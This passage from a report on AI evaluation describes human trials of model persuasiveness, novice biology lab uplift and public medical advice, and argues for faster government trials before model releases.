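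Most of the effect on opinions also faded. After a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The models' advantage over people carried over from opinions to donations, but an effect measured right after a chat is a poor guide to its size months later.

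It is also unclear whether a ranking of models by persuasiveness would carry over to everyday use. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. These were survey experiments, so they did not measure how often users would raise a political topic or how well each model could bring one up without the user noticing.

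### Laboratory work by novices

The gap between written tests and practical results is especially large in biology. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author on a laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial tested whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, such as measuring liquids and growing cells. The tasks represented parts of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results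 did not know which group each sample came from.

Only 4 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is well within the range of chance.

Written tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with internet access alone. On many of the tests, novices with models approached or exceeded the accuracy of experts and of the models working alone. Novices can therefore get useful answers from a model, at least on written tasks. On one test with long written answers, however, the models made no clear difference.

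The laboratory result leaves open whether the models helped, because so few people finished that the true effect could be anything from a fall in the success rate by three quarters to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An after-the-fact analysis of all the tasks combined estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but its result is also compatible with no effect.

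#### Lack of skill or bad advice

One explanation for the low success rates is that laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better on the cell-growing task. Of those with access to the models, 40% never uploaded a picture.

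Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), not the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

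The models had often recommended the wrong materials, which was an error in analysis rather than manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but better answers alone do not prove that novices would succeed more often.

Even a large uplift in laboratory success would probably increase the risk of a human-caused outbreak by a smaller factor, since someone who wants to cause one faces other obstacles too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of such an outbreak, though this is only their judgment.

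### Medical advice to the public

The medical trial shows most clearly where useful information gets lost between a model and its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Participants had to choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

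The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full description directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group, which did not use the models, had 1.76 times their odds of success. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group.

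The second comparison, on courses of action, is probably fairer because everybody had to choose exactly one. An answer on conditions counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap on courses of action was much smaller.

The conversations show two stages at which relevant conditions were lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
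|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of these failures happened because users left out important facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never added to it. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

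More relevant conditions were lost when users chose between the models' suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about one third of the final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

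Standard tests did not predict these results. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% when fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people, and their results did not show which situations real people would find difficult. Simulated customers, like those used to test Singapore's airport chatbot, can reveal faults in a chatbot, but they may describe their problems and understand the answers better than real customers would.

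### How quickly the results age

A common objection to trials is that developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out six months later. A benchmark, by contrast, can produce a score for a new model within days.

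This matters most for null results. If a trial finds that a model gives novices a lot of help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much. If it finds no uplift, the next model may still provide some. The situation can change quickly. Developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, but METR soon struggled to find people who would work without it. An official who approved a model in late 2026 based on the null result from the 2025 laboratory trial would make a serious mistake.

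But some causes of a null result remain even when models know more. A patient who doesn't realise that a symptom is important will leave it out unless the model asks about it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", because most tests begin with a case that somebody has already described clearly. It tests newer models on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans. It also cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies that needed immediate hospital treatment. That evaluation was not a trial with patients, so it does not show how many real users would have followed the advice.

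An old trial is therefore most useful for finding out why people failed. If they failed because the model gave wrong answers, testers can easily check whether a new model still gives them. If they failed because they lacked manual skill or didn't recognise the right answer, a higher benchmark score is much weaker evidence that anything has changed.

### Trials in the weeks before a release

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An eight-week laboratory trial would take longer than the 30 days the American framework allows, but governments could run several shorter kinds of trial.

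Trials that require only one conversation are the easiest to run. Before their main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a persuasion tournament with 9,475 conversations in three weeks. The medical trial took about eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses, but payments to its 1,298 participants totaled only about £2,900. A government with a tested platform and a panel of volunteers could probably repeat either kind of trial with a new model within a week or two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 35% to 45%, it would need about 375 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 per group, far more than the laboratory trial had.

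Recruitment can take longer when participants need particular skills, but much of it can happen before the model arrives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial that compared an unreleased model with internet access for tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited over 7,000 people, checked each of the more than 2,000 who registered, and got 527 usable test teams, so a fairly large trial before release is possible. A government that kept a pool of checked volunteers would not have to recruit from scratch for every model, although it would need secure computers and confidentiality agreements to protect the unreleased model.

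For longer work, METR's design lets testers compare a new model with its predecessor on one fixed task that takes a day, without needing another group that works without AI. If an earlier trial found that people worked 1.5 times as fast with the old model as with none, and they worked 1.8 times as fast with the new model as with the old, the total speed-up would be about 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. This calculation requires the same task and similar people in both trials, and a group without AI in the first. Governments should therefore run trials that include such a group while they can still find people willing to work without AI.

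Long laboratory trials would have to run continuously, independently of any release date. Testers could give each new model the questions that participants asked in the latest trial and check whether it still makes the mistakes that hindered them. If it doesn't, officials should treat an earlier null result as out of date and could require stronger safeguards until a new trial is finished.
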